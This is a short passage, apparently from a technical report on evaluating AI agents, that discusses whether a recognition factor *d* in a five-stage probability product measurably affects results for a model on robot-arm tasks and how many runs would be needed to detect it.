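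Even when the agent must do the recognition itself, *d* may be too close to 1 to matter. For GPT-6 Astra on the robot-arm tasks, the five-stage product was 0.19 with *d* and 0.21 without it, and an evaluator would need about 3,700 complete runs to have a good chance of telling the two apart.
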